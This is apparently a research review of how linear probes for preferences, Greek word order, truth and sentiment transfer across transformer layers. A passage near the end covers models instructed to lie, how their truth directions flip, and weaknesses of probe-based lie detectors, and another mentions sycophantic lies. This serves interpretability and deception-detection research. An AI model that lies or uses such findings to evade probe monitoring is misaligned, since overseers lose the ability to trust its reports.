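Belrose and colleagues also measured how similar the covariance matrices of the activations are at each pair of layers. Transfer penalties were lower where the covariances were more similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The two outliers dominate the raw covariances, and with them removed, the similarity declines smoothly as layers get further apart. This decline is the paper's main evidence for gradual representational drift. The correlation is harder to interpret, because penalties and covariance similarity both change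 with the distance between layers, and that alone would make them correlated. The training procedure may also have kept the lenses similar, since each started with A as the identity matrix and trained for only 250 steps.

Two layers can also be similar overall but represent a particular property along different directions. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, averaged the activations of two models over short stories about 171 emotions. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how similarly two layers arrange the same items, ignoring rotations. In Gemma-4-E4B, every pair of layers scored at least 0.73. Yet on one set of stories, the correlation between the main axis of variation and human ratings of pleasantness fell from strong to almost zero by layer 18, and the pleasantness directions at adjacent layers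 had cosines no larger than about 0.55. Some of those cosines were negative, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the direction reversed, because it was often taken from a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary.

### Preferences in Gemma-3-27B

Gilg and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks drawn from a pool of 6,000, which included maths problems, coding, fiction and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. Their probes predict this number from the residual stream at the token that closes the user's turn. They used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights and 1,000 for testing, and repeated the procedure at 20 layers between layers 2 and 59 of the model's 62.

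When probes are tested at the layer they were trained on, their correlations rise from about 0.6 at layer 2 to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, then decline slowly. Transfer between layers shows a sharper division, between early layers and a late block that begins around layer 26. Within the late block, probes moved to another layer do almost as well as probes trained there. Any two probes from this block have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and those from neighbouring layers have similarities above 0.8.

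Gilg and colleagues conclude that the model has a single preference axis that is stable across most of the network. The stable range runs from layer 26 to at least layer 59, a little over half of the layers. The starting layer is also approximate, because they sampled only about one layer in three.

The evidence for a split between early and late layers in Gemma-3-27B comes mainly from the frozen probes' scores, because cosine similarities alone would be weak evidence. At layer 32, Gilg and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of seven personas the model played, including its default assistant and an evil character. The probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, but each one predicted every other persona's preferences better than expected from the correlation between the two personas' utilities. Ying and colleagues found that pairs of truth probes with near-zero cosine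 similarity had transfer AUROCs ranging from 0.60 to 0.99.

The model may encode one preference signal in two different ways, or the early and late probes may rely on different information. The early probes might only detect what a task is about. If the model generally likes maths and dislikes harmful requests, a probe that recognises those topics will predict its choices fairly well without detecting how the model evaluates the task. An experiment at layer 32 shows that such shortcuts exist. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. Probes trained after the removals predicted utilities almost as well as the original on familiar topics, but on topics left out of training, performance collapsed after the first removal.

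If the layer 2 probe relies on the same sort of topic information, its failure at layer 40 is weak evidence of representational drift, because the two probes measured different things. Testing the early probes on topics absent from their training data would help determine whether they rely on topic information.

The choice of token matters much less than the choice of layer, at least near the end of the prompt. Gilg and colleagues compared the token that closes the user's turn, the token that names the assistant's role, and the newline just before the response. Probes trained at these three tokens had correlations within 0.01 of each other on Gemma. They also compared directions across layers at two positions, and the split between early and late directions appeared at both. Averaging over the task's own tokens worked visibly worse.

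Each of these scores comes from a probe tested at the token where it was trained, so they show that preferences are equally readable at the three tokens but not that a frozen probe would work at all of them. However, Gilg and colleagues report that late-layer probes from different positions point in essentially the same direction, which makes successful transfer likely.

### Where steering works

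The late layers may hold a stable preference axis, but Gilg and colleagues found that intervening at earlier layers changed the model's preferences more. At each of 20 layers, they added the direction of the probe trained at that layer to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26, peaked at layer 23, and collapsed above layer 35. Layer 32, where the probe predicts preferences best, is outside the 17–26 range.

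Part of the mismatch comes from the token positions. The probe reads the token at the end of the user's turn, while the steering changes the earlier task tokens. Activation patching helps connect the two. The researchers ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end-of-turn token from one run into the other. If that token carries a choice such as "whichever task came second", the model should now pick the other task.

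Copying a single layer's activation had almost no effect up to layer 24. From layer 28 to layer 34, it changed the choice in more than half of cases, and at layer 35 the effect fell back to nearly zero. This suggests that the model evaluates the tasks on their own tokens up to about layer 26, collects the result at the end-of-turn token, and has finished using it there by layer 35. Gilg and colleagues describe the evidence for this as tentative.

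On this account, much of the probe's wide transfer band covers layers that come after the information has had most of its effect on the choice. Preferences stay readable at the end-of-turn token through layer 59, but changing that token after layer 34 barely affects the choice. The steering experiment did not test whether a direction from layer 32 would work at layer 23, because it used each direction only at its own layer.

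The model doesn't need this direction to make its choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token at a given layer, the model made the same choice 98% to 99% of the time. Removing a random direction had more effect, reducing agreement to between 75% and 96%. They suggest that the choice is spread over many other directions, and that removing a random one disturbs some of them. Another possibility is that removing a random direction changes the activations more, because it gives some weight to any unusually large coordinates, while trained probes often give them little.

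### Greek word order

Zacharopoulos and colleagues based their Greek experiment on 128 template sentences. In half of them, the subject comes before the verb inside a relative clause, an order the researchers call canonical. In the other half, the verb comes before the subject. The two versions of a sentence contain the same words and mean the same thing. The main model was Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, whose layers they number from 0 to 31.

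Each probe's inputs were the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of the activations over all tokens after the word that opens the clause. Each probe therefore had four weights and an offset.

Probes trained at a single layer transferred broadly between roughly layers 5 and 19, with AUROCs above chance. When probes were tested at the layer they were trained on, their scores fell towards chance in the final layers. A separate probe, trained on layers 20 to 31 together, had below-chance AUROCs at early layers. The researchers conclude that late layers recode information about word order towards the canonical form, rather than simply losing it.

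They emphasise that this probe labelled 99.3% of the non-canonical sentences as canonical, but it also gave that label to 98.0% of the canonical sentences, so most of the 99.3% figure reflects a misplaced threshold. If the scores for each class follow bell curves of equal width, the threshold is about 2.3 standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes, and d′ is about −0.4, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.39. That would be a modest reversal, but the estimate is rough because, with 64 sentences of each type, the difference between 98.0% and 99.3% is less than one sentence per layer.

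A threshold shift could arise here because activations usually grow longer with depth, which changes their variance. A probe fitted to late layers could then place every early-layer sentence on the same side of its threshold. The signs of the probe's weights would determine which side, so labeling every sentence "canonical" would have no linguistic meaning.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues reject three other explanations: information loss, compression of the features, and a mismatch between the probe and its new inputs. They argue that a mismatch would produce noisy errors, whereas the errors they observed were nearly deterministic. But a mismatch that leaves the probe's threshold badly misplaced also produces nearly deterministic errors.

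The below-chance AUROC is better evidence, since a uniform shift can't cause it. The researchers also found that the probe weights change sign around layer 22, which fits a reversal. However, the signs of individual weights are unreliable when features are correlated, and the probes had little signal to fit in the final layers. The pooled probe's training data also starts at layer 20, before the signs change.

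Even a real change of sign in these features wouldn't show that a direction in the residual stream had reversed. It could mean, for example, that activations vary less for canonical sentences than for non-canonical ones at early layers, and more at late layers. Conversely, multiplying every activation by −1 would reverse every direction in the residual stream but leave two of the four features, variance and kurtosis, unchanged.

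The pattern recurred with 1,024 sentences and in two other models. Both models are close relatives of the first, one tuned to follow instructions and the other adapted to Greek financial texts, so this is weak evidence about language models in general. The design also cannot separate word order from canonical status, because subject-verb order was always canonical. The claim that late layers recode syntax goes well beyond this evidence. A much stronger test would use the full activation vectors and report AUROC for transfer in both directions. If scatter is equal in every direction, a reversed encoding should also produce below-chance transfer from early to late layers.

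### A Sudoku transformer and two smaller language models

Kniazev and Fijalkow also tested their 243 Sudoku probes across every pair of layers in their eight-layer transformer, using raw activations. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while probes from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly at any layer in that range.

This looks like the block in Gemma-3-27B but probably has a simpler cause. Native Sudoku probes only become nearly perfect at layer 4, which suggests that the model hasn't fully computed the state of the grid before then. Overwriting the probe directions for a cell's row, column and box disrupted the model's prediction most at layer 4, and the effect stayed large in later layers. Unlike in Gemma, the directions are most stable in the layers where changing them has the largest effects.

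The early probes may also fail less completely than the matrix suggests. The score counts a prediction as correct only if all 27 probes for a digit are right. If each were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 27 would be right only 25% of the time. The score also depends on the probes' thresholds, which ruined their accuracy across token positions.

Results in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) may show an inversion on raw activations. Yuan and Vlachos gave small models logic questions, such as whether "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice". The models nearly always answered that the second statement followed, even when it contradicted the first. Yuan and Vlachos trained probes on the first fifth of the layers to distinguish the models' correct answers from their mistakes, then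 tested them on the last two fifths. The error rate rose from 0.75% to 86.1% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 3.2% to about 86% in Gemma-4-E4B.

In one version of the dataset, "follows" is the right answer to about 70% of the questions. With those proportions, a threshold shift that made the probe put every example in one class would produce an error rate of at most 70%. An error rate of 86% would therefore require the probe to get many examples backwards.

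Yuan and Vlachos suggest that the errors occur because contradictions drift towards the other questions in late layers, so the probe misclassifies them as correct answers. This would affect only the contradictions and give an error rate near 30%, unless the test set consisted mostly of mistakes. They also warn that a general shift in the activations, or compression in the late layers, could contribute. The models almost always gave the same answer, which made a correct answer nearly equivalent to a particular type of question, so the early probes may have detected only the question's template.

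### Smooth decay, blocks and inversion

Differences between the scores make the shapes of these matrices harder to compare.

| Property and model | Score | Can a uniform shift change the score? | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, Pythia 12B | Increase in cross-entropy | Yes | Gradual loss with distance |
| Preferences, Gemma-3-27B | Correlation | No | Block from about layer 26 |
| Digits in a Sudoku grid, 8-layer model | Exact-match accuracy | Yes | Block from layer 4 to layer 7 |
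| Greek word order, Llama-Krikri-8B | AUROC on four summary statistics | No | Broad middle region; reversal from late to early layers |
| Correct answers, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-4-E4B | Error rate between two groups of layers | Yes | Possible reversal from early to late layers |

A reported band width is more trustworthy when scores drop steeply at the edge of a block than when they decay gradually. With gradual decay, a looser threshold always gives a wider band, so the width depends partly on the researcher's choice of threshold. With a steep drop, most reasonable thresholds give about the same width. The preference band in Gemma-3-27B is therefore more informative than a band of the same width would be in Pythia 12B.

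How transfer changes with distance between layers may depend as much on the property being probed as on the model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares directions related to risk-taking across the layers of four models, each 28 to 34 layers deep. Most directions had an absolute cosine of about 0.5 with their counterparts two layers away, and were close to the level of random directions at eight layers. But a direction based on risk-taking personas still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers. The relationships between different directions at the same layer stayed much the same across layers, which suggests that many directions rotate together. These figures are cosines, not transfer scores, and absolute values would hide any reversal.

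A linear map fitted between two layers should repair poor transfer if rotation is the only cause. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) offers a partial test using different models. It learns an alignment between a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Mistral-7B, then moves probes for five safety-related concepts from Qwen to Mistral. Probes from layer 14 had average AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88 across the four Mistral layers tested, while probes from layer 7 had 0.59 to 0.63. Layer 7 probes transferred much better to a larger Qwen model, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 at the first three layers tested and 0.63 at the last. They may do poorly on Mistral because they rely on different information, or because the learned alignment works badly for early layers.

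The evidence for inversion is the weakest of the three. The Greek study's AUROC results don't come from raw activations. Yuan and Vlachos do use raw activations, but they report error rates instead of AUROC, and their labels nearly coincide with question type.

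## Truth probes across layers

A truth probe classifies statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" as true or false. It can be almost perfectly accurate at both layer 6 and layer 20 of a model while relying on different information at each. In statements without "not", truth coincides with other properties, such as whether the city and country belong together. A probe that detects only this match would classify all of these statements correctly but get negated statements backwards.

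### Cities and negated cities in LLaMA-2-13B

Marks and Tegmark found early evidence in LLaMA-2-13B that the direction separating true from false statements changes across layers. As depth increases, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations are first opposite, then at right angles, then aligned. Marks and Tegmark recorded activations at the full stop, where patching experiments had located information about the whole statement, and plotted them along the two directions of greatest variation.

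The right-angle stage is at layer 12, but the plots don't give measured angles for any stage. They also show only the strongest variation, so the early layers could already contain a truth signal too weak to appear in the plots.

Their explanation relies on two features, truth and the "close association" between a city and its country. Association correlates with truth only in affirmative statements (those without "not"). If only association varies strongly, the direction from false to true statements in the affirmative set is opposite to that in the negated set. If both features vary strongly, the two directions are roughly perpendicular, and if truth varies much more than association, they align. On this account, the model represents association in earlier layers and truth in later ones.

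Model size has a similar effect. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", but in LLaMA-2-70B both kinds separated along a common direction.

The early feature could also be how probable the text is. The log probability LLaMA-2-70B gives a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for the city statements and at −0.63 for their negations, because the model gives "France" a high probability even after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the model's truth signal can't just be probability. But that test used later layers (layer 15 in the 13B model), so it doesn't show what the early layers represent.

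### General and polarity-dependent truth directions

In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed separating the part of a truth signal that ignores negation from the part that flips with it. Let A be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and let N be the same difference for negated statements. Define

G = (A + N)/2 and P = (A − N)/2

so that A = G + P and N = G − P. G is the general truth direction, which separates true from false statements with or without "not". P is the polarity-dependent direction, which separates affirmative statements correctly and negated ones in reverse. If A and N have the same length, G and P are perpendicular, and

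cos(A, N) = (|G|² − |P|²) / (|G|² + |P|²)

The cosine is close to −1 when P is much longer than G, 0 when they are equally long, and close to 1 when G is much longer. The three stages in LLaMA-2-13B can therefore arise from G growing relative to P, without either one rotating.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a case in which P dominates. At layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated facts, so the layer contained a usable truth signal for them.

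The cosine between A and N was −0.415, so by the formula above, G accounts for about 29% of the squared length of A. If the scatter were equal in every direction and negated facts were as separable as affirmative ones, this cosine would imply an AUROC of about 0.2 on the negated facts. The actual reversal was stronger, so here too the ordinary cosine gave only a rough idea of transfer.

### Truth directions at every layer

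In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes at every layer of four instruction-tuned models, two Llama and two Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained logistic regression probes without an offset on centred activations from the full stop, and scored them by AUROC.

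Four of their nine tasks involve facts about cities that the model can check without real counting.

| Task | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| F0, one fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | 1,594 |
| F1, negation | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | 1,594 |
| F2, two facts joined by "and" | One sentence stating that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 1,594 |
| F3, counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | 2,000 |

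Native scores on all four tasks were almost perfect by the early to middle layers. Scores dropped as soon as the list had three cities, so the model probably solves F3 by checking each city separately. Probes could read two harder counting tasks and three arithmetic tasks only in much later layers, if at all.

The F0 probe was almost perfect on its own task from layer 4 onward. But when Poulis and colleagues tested it on F1 at the same layer, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one. By the middle layers, it worked well on both tasks. The F0 scores alone don't show this change, because they are about the same at layer 6 and layer 20.

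The researchers also measured how much of the variance related to truth lies along each direction.

| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | the larger of the two |

These shares fit the inverted scores well. If the scatter is equal, an affirmative probe should stop inverting negated statements once G is as long as P. The shares are equal at layer 12, just after the range in which the F0 probe is inverted. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure Bürger and his co-authors found at layer 12 is a temporary stage of the computation. At layer 7, the two shares add up to less than half, which suggests that much of the truth-related variance lies in other directions.

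These accuracy tests all move a probe between tasks at a single layer. Only one analysis in the study compares layers, using the cosine similarity between probe directions for every pair of layers. For F0 to F3, probes from early layers pointed in different directions, while probes from late layers were more similar, with a sharp transition in the middle of the network. Probe directions converged less for the arithmetic and harder counting tasks. The similarity among late-layer probes resembles the late block of interchangeable preference probes in Gemma-3-27B, but Gilg and colleagues also tested those probes frozen at other layers.

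### What the early probe detects

The F0 probe's training set contains no negated statements, so the probe could not have learned to detect "not". The claim by Poulis and colleagues that early probes mainly capture surface features such as sentence polarity therefore can't be literally true of this probe. It must have learned something that differs between true and false affirmative statements and keeps the same relation to the city and country when "not" is added, such as whether the city and country match.

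Detecting such a match requires knowledge that isn't in the statement's wording, such as where Paris is. The city dataset draws its false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so "China" is equally common in true and false statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that classifiers trained only on short word sequences scored close to chance on most truth datasets. A near-perfect score at layer 4 therefore suggests that the model has already retrieved a fact but hasn't yet combined it with "not".

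*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) provides causal evidence that models combine negation with content in stages, using a task in which the model decides whether a claim follows from an assumption. Whether each sentence is negated was easiest to identify near the words where the model reads it. Whether the sentences describe the same event and whether their polarities agree still affected the answer later, and changing both together showed that they interact at the end of the claim. This supports the order that Marks and Tegmark propose, although the model here compares two sentences in the prompt, whereas with the city statements it compares a sentence with its stored knowledge.

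High native scores can lead researchers to pick a poor layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie-detection probes. On most other tests, these probes separated the classes weakly or performed close to chance. Replacement probes from later layers did well on some tests and badly on others.

### A prediction for layer 6 to layer 20

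No published study appears to have trained a truth probe at an early layer, such as layer 6, and tested it without retraining at a later one, such as layer 20, on affirmative, negated and mixed statements. The results above allow a prediction of how such a probe would perform.

A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements at layer 6 points along G₆ + P₆. At layer 20, its average score for true statements exceeds that for false ones by an amount proportional to

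(G₆ + P₆)·(G₂₀ + P₂₀) for affirmative statements

(G₆ + P₆)·(G₂₀ − P₂₀) for negated statements

If G and P keep their directions between the layers and only their lengths change, the two gaps are |G₆||G₂₀| + |P₆||P₂₀| and |G₆||G₂₀| − |P₆||P₂₀|. The first is always positive, so the moved probe should rank true affirmative statements above false ones. The second is positive only if |G₂₀|/|P₂₀| is greater than |P₆|/|G₆|.

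This condition is stricter than the one for a probe trained at the later layer, where G only has to be longer than P. If the variance shares at layer 6 are similar to those at layer 7, G would have to account for about 3.8 times as much variance as P before a probe moved from layer 6 stopped reversing the labels of negated statements. At layer 12, where G and P account for equal shares of the variance, the moved probe should still reverse those labels.

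In this example, the scatter is 1 in every direction, and G and P have lengths 2 and 4 at layer 6, close to the measured ratio. The other lengths below are invented, and all the scores are predictions.

| Where the layer 6 probe is tested | Affirmative | Negated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| A middle layer where G and P both have length 4 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Layer 20, if G has length 4 and P has shrunk to 1 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
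| Layer 20, if both signals have moved to new perpendicular directions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the third row, a probe trained at layer 20 on affirmative statements would score above 0.99 on both affirmative and negated statements. The layer 6 probe does nearly as well on affirmative statements but much worse on negated ones. Testing only affirmative statements would therefore show a wide transfer band and hide the change in what the probe direction represents. The change is clear on negated statements, where the score rises from 0.03 to 0.74 without retraining.

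The mixed AUROCs need the most care because the table assumes that adding "not" doesn't shift the average probe score. A mixed AUROC averages four comparisons: true with false affirmative statements, true with false negated statements, true affirmative with false negated statements, and true negated with false affirmative statements. If negated statements scored 4 units lower overall, the mixed AUROC in the third row would fall from 0.88 to 0.69, although the separate AUROCs for affirmative and negated statements would stay the same. Researchers should therefore report AUROCs for each kind of statement as well as for both together.

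The prediction's weakest assumption is that G and P keep their directions. In the third row, this assumption implies a cosine of 0.65 between affirmative probes from layers 6 and 20. A much lower cosine in real data would suggest that the directions had changed, which would bring the scores closer to those in the last row. But sampling noise and the covariance correction in logistic regression also lower cosines, so only the frozen-probe test could show whether the directions had changed.

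Training a probe on both kinds of statement should help it keep detecting truth when it is moved. With equal numbers of each, the P components cancel and the difference in means points along G. In the example, this probe would have an AUROC of 0.92 on each kind at layer 6 and 0.998 at layer 20. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the training set improved transfer to other datasets, mostly because the probes got better at negated translations of Spanish words. They tested this at one layer, so the benefit when a probe is moved between layers is also a prediction.

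### What later layers do to an earlier truth axis

Vicidomini provides the closest available measurements of how later layers affect an earlier truth direction. Each transformer layer adds the output of its attention heads to each token's representation, then adds the output of a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Vicidomini fitted a truth axis at one layer and measured whether the outputs of later components were, on average, further towards the "true" side for true statements than for false ones. In dense models, which run the same feed-forward network on every token, attention generally widened the gap between true and false statements, and the feed-forward networks narrowed it.

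A probe moved to a later layer receives the sum of these contributions, so its class gap can shrink even while attention keeps adding to it. The feed-forward networks cancel little of the signal directly. In six models, after the layer where truth was most readable, removing the part of their output along the axis raised AUROC by only 0.014 on average. Removing a random direction instead made almost no difference.

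Switching off the feed-forward networks altogether for three layers had a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, AUROC at the end of those layers rose from 0.712 to 0.815 with a refitted axis, but only to 0.757 with the axis from the unmodified model. Part of the recovered signal therefore lay in a different direction. These experiments used pairs of affirmative statements, so they measure G and P together and don't show which one the later layers weaken.

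Vicidomini also found that truth axes from two early layers of Qwen2.5-3B had cosines of only 0.049 and 0.079 with the axis from the most readable layer. Truth wasn't yet readable at those early layers, so their axes were mostly noise. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) offer a similar caution in *How Context Shapes Truth*. They compared truth directions with and without supporting text at each layer of four models, and found them nearly perpendicular in early layers, where probe accuracy was usually low. Noise is much less likely to explain the early F0 probes in Llama-3.1-8B, because a noisy direction wouldn't have near-perfect native scores or consistently invert the negated statements.

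### When the prompt asks for a lie

Instructions to lie produce the opposite sequence. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer honestly or to lie about whether statements were true, and compared the difference-in-means direction for truth under the two instructions. The directions were roughly parallel once the classes had separated, then became perpendicular, and were nearly opposite in later layers. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) had found a similar change by moving probes between honest and lying prompts. Up to about layer 23, some probes on attention-head outputs reached 90% accuracy after the move. In later layers, the accuracy of many fell as low as 10%.

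A natural explanation is that the early direction represents whether the statement is true and the late direction represents the answer the model is about to give. Under honest instructions the two match, so probes trained and tested at the same layer appear to detect truth at both depths. Neither study moves a probe between layers. If this explanation is right, a late probe trained on honest prompts should label true statements false and false statements true when tested at its own layer on prompts that tell the model to lie, while an early probe should not.

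Retraining a probe under each instruction can't distinguish between the two possibilities. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained probes to predict the "True" or "False" output that the instruction called for, and accuracy was high with truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. But when the required output is always the opposite of the truth, a probe that can predict one can predict the other equally well with its sign flipped.

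Even an honest instruction to judge whether the statement is correct changes the direction a truth probe learns. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for F0 to F2 trained with this instruction were almost perpendicular to those trained without it. The results were similar when both prompts ended in a full stop, so the change of final token from a full stop to a colon doesn't explain the difference. A test of transfer between layers should therefore use the same prompt at both layers.

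### Is there a single truth direction?

Researchers disagree about whether one truth direction works for every kind of statement. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and mathematics, to detect whether a model's own answers were correct. Most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5 and transferred poorly, though probes did transfer between general-knowledge datasets. A probe trained on six datasets did not perform as well on the seventh as a probe trained on the seventh itself.

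Ying and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion using true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lies (AUROCs of about 0.55), in which a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. A probe trained on all the data together did well in every case, so there was a general direction that the narrower probes had missed. The two studies are compatible if a model has both general and specialised truth directions, as Ying and colleagues propose.

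Probes trained on the same narrow dataset at layers 6 and 20 could pick up different specialised signals, so transfer between them might fail even if the general truth direction had stayed the same. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA transferred poorly to a dataset of hallucinated answers without any change of layer, scoring 0.18 to 0.47, while a probe trained on that dataset reached 0.99. Training probes on several datasets improved transfer to new datasets in five instruction-tuned models.

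Training probes on varied statements at both layers would make it easier to attribute a loss of accuracy to the change of layer. It would also be a fairer test of the late-layer convergence that Poulis and colleagues found, because they trained each probe on a single task. Even at layer 25, where simple factual probes worked well on one another's tasks, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on a longer list of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a native probe. Similar probe directions across the late layers therefore show that the encoding of simple factual truth has become more stable, but not that the model uses the same direction for every kind of truth.

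## Sentiment probes and the storage of clause meaning at punctuation

Researchers often train truth probes on activations at a full stop, a token with no meaning of its own. This makes sense only if the model stores information about the preceding statement there. Much of the evidence for this comes from a study of sentiment (how positive or negative a text is). In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) examined GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that the models store a clause's sentiment at a later comma, full stop or noun, which they call summarization.

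### A sentiment direction from a few adjectives

The researchers built short film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", filling the gaps with either two positive words or two negative ones. At each layer, they used the residual stream at the adjective to find a sentiment direction and kept the verbs for testing.

Five methods each produced a sentiment direction. Two were logistic regression and the difference in means. Two others used no labels. K-means clustering splits the activations into two groups and takes the difference between the group centres, and principal component analysis takes the direction of greatest variation. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for the direction that most influences whether the model continues with a positive or a negative word. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five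 directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other, and at most 0.024 with a random direction.

The k-means results for GPT-2 small show how well these directions carry over to new words at each layer. The adverbs come from a different template, about a traveller walking to a destination.

| Layer where the direction was trained and tested | Held-out adjectives | Verbs | Adverbs |
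|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 65.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 84.2% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 68.4% |
| 12 | 33.3% | 58.3% | 31.6% |

Accuracy on adjectives and verbs reaches 100% too early in the network to be much use for studying the effect of depth. Accuracy on adverbs starts at chance, peaks in the middle of the network and then falls. In the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, adverb accuracy also peaked near the middle, at 94.7% in layer 11. The test sets were small (every adjective and verb score is a multiple of one-twelfth). Because accuracy depends on the probe's decision threshold, a shift in the average activation between adjectives and adverbs could also explain some of the low scores.

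The collapse at layer 12 affects even the adjectives, possibly because the residual stream at the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token. In this template, a comma follows the adjective whether the review is positive or negative.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the activation that lies along the direction. If d is a direction of length 1, a is the activation in the text the model is processing and a′ is the matching activation from the other text, the new activation is

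a − (a·d)d + (a′·d)d

Patching along a direction d leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. In Pythia-1.4B, patching along the DAS direction reversed the model's preference between positive and negative words in every template review. Patching along the other four directions did so in 73% to 86% of cases.

The researchers then tried 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film review sentences labelled by people for sentiment. The DAS direction reversed the model's answer for 53.5% of the pairs, the other four directions for 12% to 17%, and a random direction for 0.6%. So a direction learned from a handful of adjectives only partly carries over to real reviews, and it carries over much better when the researchers chose it for its effect on the output.

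Patching on real reviews worked best near the middle of the model. However, the researchers trained and applied each direction at the same layer, so the result doesn't measure transfer between layers.

### When "doubt" becomes positive

In one experiment, the researchers took the k-means direction from the first layer of GPT-2 small and, without refitting it, measured the activations along it at every later layer. In "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" moves from the negative side to the positive side. Across 27 examples of negated words, the sign changed between layers 1 and 10 in 96% of cases. The other four methods gave figures between 78% and 100%, though the size of the change varied more than twofold.

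A sign change like this can look like below-chance transfer. If "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" is labeled negative, a probe frozen at layer 1 classifies the word correctly at layer 1 and incorrectly at layer 10. But the phrase is reassuring, so the layer 10 output may be correct for the phrase as a whole. In that case, the content at that token has changed while the code, the direction that represents positive sentiment, has stayed the same.

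Suppose a test set contains 50 sentiment words in plain sentences and 50 in negated ones, with equal numbers of positive and negative words in each half. At layer 1, a probe detects the sentiment of the word alone, and at layer 10 it detects the sentiment of the phrase. If the words are labeled by their dictionary sentiment, the probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5, as though the signal had disappeared. If they are labeled by their meaning in context, it rises from 0.5 to 1. With only the negated words and dictionary labels, AUROC would fall from 1 to 0, as it would if the model had reversed its encoding of sentiment.

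Retraining the probe doesn't solve the problem if the labels stay the same. A new probe trained at layer 10 on dictionary labels might still do well, because the residual stream may keep information about the original word. The new probe's direction would differ from the old probe's, and a researcher could mistake the difference for representational drift.

The flip rates alone don't prove that the content changed, because all 27 examples contain a negation. The words would also flip if GPT-2 small reversed its sentiment direction for every word by layer 10. A matched set of sentences without negation would distinguish these explanations. For example, "doubt" in "I doubt it" should stay negative if only the content changes, but flip if the model reverses its sentiment direction.

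The best evidence for a change of content comes from individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward networks. Tigges and colleagues studied neurons whose output is unusually close to the sentiment direction. One neuron in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" when it follows a negation. They traced its input to a layer 1 attention head that attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". Other neurons respond to negative words after contractions such as "didn't", or to "but" after "not bad". We would expect these responses if the model updates a word's sentiment along an existing direction, but the researchers picked the examples by hand and call them anecdotal.

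### How a comma comes to hold a clause's sentiment

A comma starts with the same vector whatever the sentence before it means, so any sentiment found there must have arrived through attention heads.

Tigges and colleagues first saw this sort of copying in GPT-2 small, though the token was a noun. The model uses nine attention heads to complete the template review. Some attend directly from the final token to the adjective and verb. Others, mainly in layer 7, copy sentiment from those words to the second "movie", where heads in layers 8 and 9 read it. This indirect route has a modest effect in such a short text. Patching the two main copying heads through the heads that read from "movie" changed the model's preference by 7% and 4%.

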